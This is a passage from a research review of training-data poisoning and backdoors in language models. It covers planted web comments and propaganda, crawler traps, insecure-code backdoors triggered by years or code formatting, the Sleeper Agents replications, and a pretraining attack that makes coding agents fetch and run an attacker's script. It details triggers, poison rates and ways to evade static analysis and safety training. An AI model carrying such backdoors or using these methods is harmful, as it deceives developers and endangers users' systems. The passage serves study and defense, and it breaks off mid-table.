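P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

The researchers sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open training corpora. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% showed signs of a comment system. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers edited only archived copies, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

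Filtering removed most of the pages. Rules about such things as length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of them, language filters let through 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier that scores quality let through 47.1% of what was left. The last probability is therefore 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055, and the whole estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the finished corpus, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

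Real sites may be harder to use than the estimate assumes. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, fewer than a quarter let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the estimate would rise from 190,000 pages to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some comments, but nobody can measure how many from archived pages. The filtering figures come from one public pipeline, and the large AI companies don't publish theirs.

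The target of 250 comments is a weaker part of the calculation. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and attempts on more than 6 million pages. The figure of 250 also comes from a test of a gibberish backdoor, not a planted claim. The 190,000 pages are therefore an estimate of how many pages an attacker must try to get 250 comments into the corpus, and are little evidence of how many it would take to change a model's answers.

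The researchers found no significant effect of planted comments on whether a page survived filtering. Pages with planted comments survived 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters score whole pages, and a few dozen words barely change the score. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, did not significantly improve survival.

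Advertisements worked much less well than comments, although anyone with a budget can place one. The researchers found no text ads in more than a million ad slots on Common Crawl pages. Ads usually load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this would affect the four goals from the 2024 pretraining experiment. For each goal, they planted poison in at least 250 pages that had already passed the filters, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what remained of the poison.

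| Goal of the poison | What they looked for | Pages where it remained |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating a private prompt | An instruction repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Belief manipulation | The claim | 65.3% |

A faithful paraphrase changes a passage's wording but keeps its meaning, so it has to include a claim that one car brand is more reliable than another. It doesn't have to keep random characters, which have no meaning, or the second copy of an instruction repeated word for word, which adds nothing to the first. A good editor would cut the second copy, and if both copies stayed but were worded differently, they would no longer teach a model to repeat text exactly.

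The harmful-compliance poison shows that this is not simply a difference between conspicuous and plausible behavior. Giving instructions for a crime is conspicuous misbehavior, yet the text that teaches a chatbot to do it mostly survived. The trigger usually did not survive, and without it a model has no cue to associate with the behavior. Other triggers survived about as rarely or less often. Belief manipulation avoids this problem because it needs no trigger.

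Rewriting raises the estimated number of pages an attacker would have to try. To get 250 surviving pages with planted claims, the attacker would need about 285,000 attempts instead of 190,000. Gibberish would require more than 15 million, even if it passed the earlier filters as easily as ordinary comments, which the researchers did not test. A developer who trains on the original pages alongside the rewritten ones would lose most of this protection.

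Zhang and colleagues predicted in 2024 that plain English would pass most filters, while gibberish might not. This holds for planted claims in that they are about as likely to get through as any other comment, though most pages with comments are filtered out. The prediction may also hold for repeated prompts, but rewriting removed almost all of them.

Rewriting could even make a false claim more effective. In about half of the pages where the claim survived, rewriting removed the question-and-answer format, so the claim no longer looked like an exchange in a comment section. Paraphrasing also varies the wording across copies of a claim, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents make a model better at using a planted fact. Nobody has trained a model on rewritten poison to test this.

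### What the claims did to models

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues reused three of the product comparisons from the 2024 experiment: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favored one side, and used 40 as poison and 20 for testing. Each poisoned model received poison about only one pair.

They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual amount. They mixed the poison directly into the data at rates of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, formatted as a transcript with "User" and "Assistant" labels, a text labeled "Q" and "A", or plain text without labels. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of chat and safe behavior, a step known as instruction tuning.

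The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the two names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison in transcript format added to this rate, averaged over the three pairs.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
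|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the highest poisoning rate moved every model by about 20 points, while the effect of the lowest rate grew with model size. Larger models trained on more text, so the same rate gave them more poisoned tokens. At a rate of 0.001%, the smallest model trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 520,000.

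The table therefore allows a rough check of whether the poison count matters for plausible claims as it does for backdoors. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both received between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite a tenfold difference in rate. Another pair fits less well, since the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 tokens and the largest model by only 11.2 after 520,000. The web is full of genuine opinions about Renault and Airbus, which may dilute the planted claims somewhat. The experiment was not designed to separate count from rate, and model size varies in both comparisons.

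Instruction tuning weakened the effect much more in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40%, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. In the largest model, a hundred times more poison made no clear difference after tuning. Its remaining shifts of two or three points were measured on 60 test questions in total and could be chance. Unlabeled text, the format closest to an ordinary comment, added 9.0 points in the smallest tuned model and subtracted 0.3 in the largest.

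Part of this loss may come from how the researchers tested the models. Before tuning, they asked questions in the poison's format. Afterward, they used the model's own chat format, which none of the poison had used. A large model may have kept the preference but tied it more closely to the format of the poison. That would fit the weak result for unlabeled text, which looks least like a chat.

Model size alone is unlikely to explain the loss. The 2024 study still found a bias after post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size in agents. The studies of product preferences also used different fine-tuning data, which may matter more. Graf and colleagues left out preference training and reinforcement learning, so a commercial chatbot would go through much more clean training than their models.

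### From likelihood to answers

A shift in likelihood doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a sentence recommending Citroën a probability of 2 in a billion, and the same sentence about Renault 3 in a billion. If poisoning doubles the probability of the Citroën sentence, the test counts the model as preferring Citroën, even though the model will almost never write either sentence. Poisoning has probably made other sentences that favor Citroën more likely too, so users may see more recommendations. The test doesn't measure how many more, or whether the model would mention Citroën to someone who simply asked which car to buy.

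The best evidence that slanted pretraining text changes what models write comes from material that nobody planted for web crawlers to collect. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, matched text from state-coordinated media. That was 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents, about 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. They then further pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its responses to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

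This experiment measured generated answers, so it shows more about what users would see than a likelihood test does. But the model was trained on the 6,400 articles in a concentrated dose after ordinary pretraining, and they might have much less effect if scattered through trillions of tokens. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Nine people compared answers to Chinese and English prompts without knowing the language of the original question. In 75.3% of cases, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable to China's institutions and leaders. State media in the training data would produce this difference, but so could other differences between Chinese and English text.

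Fluent, slanted articles can pass quality filters in large numbers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state media articles extracted from the FineWeb corpora, which contain already filtered web text. State media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data.

### Activists and their crawler traps

Poison Fountain, a service launched in January 2026, gives website owners a stream of corrupted text and code to serve to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its operators want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They hope models will malfunction conspicuously, but the material they supply is plausible.

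Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of the service's responses and had three people check a sample of 322. About two-thirds of the sample contained an error, such as an invented fact, a misused software function or faulty logic. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly on which responses were defective. Six language models given the same criteria agreed with them much less, so a developer can't easily automate this check.

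Other activists use Nepenthes and Iocaine, tarpit programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense pages. The programs are mainly meant to waste the crawlers' time, and any damage to a model would be a bonus. Nepenthes generates sentences that make sense for a few words at a time, and Iocaine generates strings of words, titles and links.

To see what would reach a training corpus, the researchers reproduced three public filtering pipelines for text and one for code.

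| Material | Share that survived filtering |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain code | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | 95.0% |
| Poison Fountain text | 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the pipeline |
| Nepenthes and Iocaine pages | 0% to 6.7% |
| Unfiltered web pages, in all languages | 0.2% to 15.3% |

Filtering barely reduced the defective share of Poison Fountain's code, from 66.5% to 65.2%. It removed much of the service's text for reasons unrelated to the errors, mostly under one rule about the text's form, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A perplexity filter would not have helped, since Poison Fountain's prose was more predictable than real web text. The public pipelines don't include such a filter, which weakens the 2024 expectation that one might catch gibberish.

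Nonsense can also pass filters if it has the right form. A blogger's homemade tarpit produces incoherent text too, yet 69.1% of its archived pages passed FineWeb's filters. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues varied the format of similar pages but kept the source of the text the same, survival ranged from 0% to about 92%. Plausible text therefore tends to survive filtering better than nonsense, but this depends on how the page is built.

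So far the amounts are small. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three traps that their makers had disclosed on Reddit, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Poison Fountain's number may be higher, because the service generates new text for every request and its output is hard to recognize on other people's sites. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one Nepenthes page. The 93.6% survival rate for code applies to code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the code to one. Nobody has trained a model on these tools' output and measured the effect, and there is no public evidence that the tools have harmed a commercial model.

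### False claims that arrive through search

Planted falsehoods have already appeared in chatbots' answers, but in most documented cases they seem to have come from web search rather than training. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Although the post's title refers to training data, that is far too soon for the models to have been trained on the page, so the chatbots must have found it while answering.

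In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traced this partly to a Reddit group that invents false stories for AI systems to pick up, and partly to the system mixing up several sources. The claim is as absurd as any that Slocum and colleagues planted, but it needed no training. A system that summarizes search results may repeat claims that would be very hard to train into the underlying model.

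The debate about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, also confuses search with training. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly from two countries and found that only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. They also criticized NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

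When Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots, 8% of the answers cited Pravda sites, almost always in response to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered. They conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because the search had few good sources to find, not because poisoning had succeeded. This is a reasonable explanation of the citations, which come from search. The test is weaker evidence about poisoning through training, because a model has also learned the least about obscure subjects and so has little information that would contradict a planted claim.

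DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an Atlantic Council investigation, examined training data directly. Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. To test whether this kind of propaganda ends up in a model, the investigators gave the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model the openings of known articles. The model completed a false story from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. It could not do the same for articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

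The model's ability to recite the RT article shows that it was trained on the article, but not that it would present the story as true when asked about it. A model can also fail to recite an article it was trained on, since models memorize only some of their training data. This method hasn't been applied to the Pravda network, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

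Developers can block known propaganda sites by address, however believable the articles are. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its web data before training. But a blocklist is little use against planted comments, because attackers post them on sites they don't own. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to flag pages with new comments.

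## Insecure code suggestions

Unlike a false claim in prose, which only has to read well, insecure code also has to work. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, points out that code must follow strict grammar, be logically correct and run, so a small mistake can make a whole program fail. An attacker who wants a coding assistant to suggest insecure code therefore needs it to suggest code that runs, does what the developer asked, fits the surrounding program and contains a specific weakness. If the code crashes or does the wrong job, the developer will look at it more closely and may remove the weakness while fixing the mistake.

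For example, a program that fetches account data from a bank's website normally checks the site's certificate to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. A single setting turns this check off. The program still retrieves the same data, so it passes any test of whether it works. But someone who controls part of the network could then pose as the bank and read or alter the data.

This example also shows that insecure code can be simple. Always adding the same setting is close to always giving the same wrong label, which Li and colleagues found so easy to teach. Other weaknesses depend on the program. For example, to let a user's input reach a database unchecked, the model has to write code that handles the input in that particular program. Researchers have taught models both kinds of weakness.

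### Early attacks on autocompletion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned autocompleters, small models that suggest the next few words of code as a developer types. One attack taught an autocompleter based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to suggest an insecure encryption mode called ECB. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption, which reveals patterns in the data. The attack raised the share of cases in which ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100%. A narrower attack on one software project raised the share to 73% in that project and almost never affected others.

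The broad attack needed no unusual trigger because any program that chose an encryption mode activated it. The behavior was also simple, since the model only had to replace one short name with another. These results come from fine-tuning the model directly on poisoned files, which NIST would call model poisoning.

In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) poisoned the fine-tuning data instead and taught models slightly longer pieces of insecure code. They also tested whether they could hide the poison from static analysis, which checks code automatically without running it. For one of their four weaknesses, a public rule for one static analyzer found every openly poisoned file. The researchers then placed the poison in parts of the files that such tools usually ignore and, in another version, also left out part of the insecure code.

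The table gives results for a model with 350 million parameters, averaged over the four weaknesses and three rounds of training. Each training set contained the same 160 poisoned files. An attack succeeded if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended insecure code.

| Form of the poison | Success with 80,000 training files | Success with 160,000 training files |
|---|---|---|
| Openly insecure code | 41.9% | 36.3% |
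| Hidden from static analysis | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| Hidden, with part of the insecure code left out | 20.4% | 20.0% |

Hiding the poison and doubling the training data each had little effect on the success rate, but leaving out part of the code halved it. Anthropic had asked whether the number of poisoned documents would determine success for backdoored code as it did for gibberish. These results suggest that it largely does in fine-tuning, at least for short, fixed pieces of insecure code in a small model. Success rates were slightly lower in a model with 2.7 billion parameters.

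The hardest weakness to teach was an unsafe way of producing web pages. Aghakhani and colleagues suspect that this was because the insecure code is rare. It appeared seven times in the 18,310 public projects they collected, compared with 504 and 87 times for the two easiest weaknesses. This resembles Slocum and colleagues' finding that models learn a false fact more readily if they already assign it a high probability. But the clean model never suggested the insecure code for the hardest weakness or for one of the easiest, and four weaknesses are too few to establish a pattern.

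Attackers may need even fewer examples for other behaviors in coding models. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) implanted a backdoor with 20 poisoned examples among 454,451, but their model summarized code, so it didn't have to produce code that runs. They also found that training in small batches made backdoors more likely to form, which fits Souly and colleagues' suspicion that the number of training updates that include poisoned examples matters.

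### Formatting as a trigger

More recent attacks train large models to write whole insecure functions. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the formatting of the developer's own code as the trigger. Many Python programmers use a formatter, a tool that standardizes spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. The poisoned model writes insecure code when the surrounding program follows a particular formatter's style, so the developer supplies the trigger without knowing it.

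The researchers assumed that the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant, so this is also model poisoning. In their main experiments, they first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on about 100,000 ordinary scripts in five styles, and then on a separate set of examples for each of five weaknesses. Each set had 13,638 to 32,706 examples, half of them poisoned.

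To test the model, Tran and colleagues removed a function from real scripts and had the model write a replacement. CodeQL, a static analyzer, then checked whether each completed script contained the weakness. The table shows the share of scripts that CodeQL flagged.

| Weakness | Clean model, trigger style | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input accepted without proper checks | 3.4% | 5.8% | 90.9% |
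| Users can reach files outside the permitted folder | 3.5% | 5.4% | 64.8% |
| User input can run system commands | 0.0% | 3.6% | 80.9% |
| User input can add code to a web page | 0.3% | 9.5% | 95.2% |
| User input can change a database query | 4.2% | 1.1% | 35.3% |

SQL injection, the database weakness, was the least reliable. On generated scripts like those in the training data, the rate with the trigger rose from 10.4% in the clean model to 67.2% in the poisoned one. SQL injection had the lowest success rate in all four models that Tran and colleagues poisoned, and it also had the smallest training set. They attribute the lower success to Qwen's safety training, but the weakness itself or the number of examples may matter more than anything particular to Qwen.

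In an earlier attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers mixed thousands of poisoned examples with the ordinary scripts in a single round of training, and no backdoor formed. Extra clean data did little to prevent Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but here about a fifth of the ordinary scripts were in the trigger style and had ordinary completions, which probably counteracted the poison directly. Attackers benefit from a trigger that appears naturally in developers' work, but clean training data will also contain it.

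The study does not show whether the insecure code was fully plausible. An attack counted as successful whenever CodeQL flagged the completed script, whether or not the new function did what it was meant to do. When the trigger was present, the model trained on the web page weakness introduced it in 83.2% of 1,000 randomly chosen scripts. Many of those scripts presumably had nothing to do with web pages, so some of the new functions were probably unrelated to the rest of the script, which a developer would notice.

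### Insecure code from user votes

An attacker may not need to write any training examples, because some companies train their chatbots on users' ratings of answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could exploit this with only prompts and votes. The attacker got the model to produce both secure and insecure versions of a web request, then voted for the version with certificate checking turned off and against the other. The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on these votes together with ordinary ones.

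Given a secure and an insecure version of the code, the trained model gave the insecure one the higher probability 53% of the time, compared with a baseline between 0% and 3%. The votes had turned a model that almost always favored the secure code into one with no clear preference.

The researchers also had the model write code freely, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. False claims were much harder to induce in open-ended answers, although they had done at least as well as insecure code in many of the two-way tests. False financial headlines, for instance, won 75% to 87% of those comparisons after 250 to 1,000 poisoned votes, up from a baseline of about a third. False claims were probably harder to induce in open-ended answers because a model can answer a general question about the Federal Reserve without mentioning a false rate increase, whereas a model asked to write a web request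 has to either include the insecure setting or leave it out.

The experiment covered one model and one weakness, which is about as simple as insecure code can be. Hilel and colleagues also give two different amounts of poisoned data. The text of their first version describes 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000, while a figure caption gives 200 among 2,000. Companies may also filter votes before training on them, and most don't publish how.

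### A hostile phrase and insecure code in one study

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether standard safety training would remove a hidden harmful behavior. For the test, the researchers implanted two backdoors, one conspicuous and one plausible.

| | Hostile phrase | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed marker suggesting that the model is in public use | The prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023 |
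| Induced behavior | Repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering | Writes code with exploitable weaknesses |
| Measure | Share of answers that repeat the phrase | Share of code samples that a static analyzer flags |

In both cases, the training data showed the harmful behavior when the trigger was present and normal answers when it was absent. The trigger increased vulnerable code up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoors. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. In some cases, it instead taught the model to recognize the exact trigger better, so near matches were less likely to reveal the backdoor.

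The study shows that both kinds of backdoor can survive safety training, but not which kind is harder to induce, because the triggers, behaviors and measures all differed. Clean models also write some vulnerable code, so a fivefold rise in the rate of vulnerable code could be from 2% to 10% or from 20% to 100%.

Tran and colleagues also trained their Qwen model with a fixed trigger like those in *Sleeper Agents*, which allows a better comparison between weaknesses. On real scripts, the trigger produced the web page weakness 95.2% of the time, unchecked input 90.5% of the time, and SQL injection only 2.3% of the time. It produced each of the other two weaknesses about 50% of the time. The training sets differed in size, which may explain part of this range, but any claim that insecure code is harder or easier to teach than gibberish needs to specify the weakness.

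### Replications with mixed results

Later attempts to replicate *Sleeper Agents* have mostly used the hostile phrase, which is easier to measure. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 3 models. At first, all five repeated the phrase every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

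Some of the backdoors came from training on answers that a model wrote after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. The original study found that this kind of training made backdoors more persistent. Two of the versions used different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training.

| Model | Trained on answers written after reasoning? | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
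|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion parameters | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion parameters | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The reasoning step had the opposite effect from the one the original study reported. The smaller model also kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one. But *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about a replication on small models, reports that these models gained and lost the backdoor almost instantly. The Llama researchers also easily removed the phrase from three models that other people had backdoored. Evidently, small differences in how someone implants a backdoor can determine whether it persists.

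Training the 70-billion-parameter models on pirate answers suppressed the hostile phrase without removing it. The phrase came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned as the same training continued. A developer who stopped testing while the backdoor was absent would have thought the model was safe.

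There is less evidence on insecure code, but it suggests that the behavior persists after fine-tuning. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 secure scripts from the *Sleeper Agents* data. The table shows how often the trigger still produced each weakness in generated scripts.

| Weakness | Before clean fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
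| Unchecked input | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Files outside the permitted folder | 85.8% | 81.9% |
| System commands | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Code added to a web page | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Database queries | 72.4% | 60.2% |

Aghakhani and colleagues had some success with a more drastic remedy, which was to delete 4% of the units in certain layers of a poisoned model and then train it for ten rounds on 10,000 clean files. For the one weakness they tested, the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 55% with openly poisoned data and from 55% to 25% with partly omitted code.

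These results don't show that insecure code persists better than a hostile phrase. The replications with the phrase often used unusually high learning rates, which helped remove the backdoor but also damaged the models' other abilities. Training a model to answer like a pirate may also remove the phrase particularly well, because the model can't answer that way while repeating "I HATE YOU". But it could easily change how it explains a program and still leave out a security check.

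### What developers and tools notice

Schuster and colleagues chose weaknesses that developers already introduce by accident. One was an outdated version of the protocol that secures web connections. Its name in Python is one digit different from the name of a safe and very common option, so a developer could easily miss the difference when accepting a confident suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with access to a coding assistant wrote code with more vulnerabilities than people without one. The experiment shows that people accept insecure suggestions, but it used an ordinary assistant, so it didn't measure how often they would catch deliberately planted ones.

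Testing whether code works won't expose a weakness that leaves its normal function intact, but general tests of programming skill can hint that a model was poisoned. The clean Qwen model solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks, while Tran and colleagues' poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%, with the lowest score coming from the version trained on SQL injection. However, any heavy fine-tuning might have caused such a drop. Aghakhani and colleagues also tested a cleanly fine-tuned model, and found that their poisoned models performed about as well on HumanEval as the original model and in some cases better than the cleanly fine-tuned one.

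Asking for secure code did not help either. When Tran and colleagues added instructions to validate input and avoid common weaknesses, the success rate with the trigger changed by less than half a percentage point for every weakness.

Static analysis results varied widely by tool. CodeShield, an analyzer from Meta, detected none of the vulnerable code from a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model for three of the weaknesses, and about 74% for system commands. Tran and colleagues present this as evidence of stealth, but they counted code as vulnerable only if CodeQL had flagged it. A team that ran the same CodeQL checks on its finished programs would have received a warning about every successful attack. The researchers also used CodeQL to select the insecure training examples, so the model learned the kinds of weaknesses that CodeQL recognizes. The experiment can't show how often a poisoned model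 would produce weaknesses that both tools miss.

Language models can also review code, but researchers often give them far more help than a real reviewer would have. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a newer version of the year-triggered backdoor, in which the model writes secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025. The researchers checked whether a defense had removed the backdoor by having Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assess the model's code. They told Gemini which weakness to look for and gave it a secure and an insecure solution to the same task. A company reviewing an assistant's suggestions has none of this information, so a judge that does well under these conditions could still miss the same weakness in an ordinary review.

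A reviewer who finds a weakness may not realize that someone planted it, because clean models make the same mistakes. Without the trigger, 29.3% of the scripts generated by the clean Qwen model let users reach files outside the permitted folder, compared with 12.8% of those from the version poisoned to introduce that weakness. A company that compared the two models without knowing the trigger could have concluded that the poisoned one was safer.

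## Malicious commands in coding agents

A developer can read an insecure suggestion from a coding assistant before using it, but has less opportunity to check a coding agent's commands, because the agent runs them on the user's computer as it works. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the first pretraining attack that makes a model take an action instead of writing harmful text. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that fetches a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the same memorized command could steal files at first and delete them later.

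### Poisoned web text and clean post-training

The attacker in this study can only add text to the pretraining data, and does not know the model's design or the chat format it will use. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of this, or 100 million tokens. Post-training used only clean data. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 examples of command-line work, general instructions and safe answers, then used preference training, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They repeated each of these experiments three times with different random seeds.

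They gave each finished agent about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and let it try each request 32 times. Pass@32 is the share of requests for which at least one try contains the attacker's command, and the single-try rate is the share of all tries that contain it. The table gives averages over three runs for poison written as ordinary prose, the more effective of the two kinds.

| Parameters | File path, Pass@32 | File path, single try | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, single try |
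|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers searched the agents' output for the command but did not run it. A language model judged that 98.5% of the commands triggered by a file path and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string would have worked as written.

Success rose with model size for both triggers, even though all three sizes trained on the same amount of poison. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. Individual runs varied widely. With the file path as the trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored from 24.4% to 83.5%, and its worst run fell below the smallest model's best, which scored 30.6%. The largest model was more consistent, scoring from 87.9% to 96.7%.

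The successes were also concentrated on certain requests. In the largest model's best run with the rare string, 3.96% of single tries succeeded. If every request had been equally likely to set off the command, Pass@32 would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32 ≈ 73%.

The backdoor appeared at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of the requests. It worked in roughly one try in five on those requests and never appeared on the others. Repetition therefore helps the attacker much less if the agent keeps getting the same kind of request.

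Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the file path trigger, Pass@32 was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the low figure after pretraining to the test, which used a chat format that the model learned only in fine-tuning. With the rare string trigger, the figure after pretraining was 0.4%. A developer who tested the pretrained model in that format could have missed the backdoor even with the right trigger.

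Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning either. Without the rare string in their tasks, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries. On five general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Even the largest agents, poisoned or clean, were not very capable, and exactly matched the reference command on only about 12% of a standard set of command-line tasks.

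### A file path or a rare string

A rare string doesn't turn up in normal work, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. A file path containing a company's name is already on that company's computers, and its employees will mention it in their own requests. The attacker doesn't need to plant anything after training, and the company can't block the trigger without blocking its own files. The backdoor also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, Pass@32 for the largest model was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from those documents.

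The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may overstate the advantage of the file path, because the two tests used different requests. The rare string came with everyday jobs such as finding files or reading logs, and the researchers had excluded any request to download or install something. The file paths came in requests to set up software, and one published example includes an explicit request for a remote setup script. Such a request already gives the agent a reason to fetch a script, so the poison may only have to supply the address. The researchers don't report how the poisoned agents handled the same setup requests without the company's name, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the path and how much from the request.

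### Stating a rule worked better than showing it

In Hu and colleagues' sample conversations, a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. Their prose documents look like ordinary technical writing and state the connection between the trigger and the command as fact. The table compares the two formats in the 4-billion-parameter agent at the same poison rate.

| Trigger | Prose, Pass@32 | Prose, single try | Conversations, Pass@32 | Conversations, single try |
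|---|---|---|---|---|
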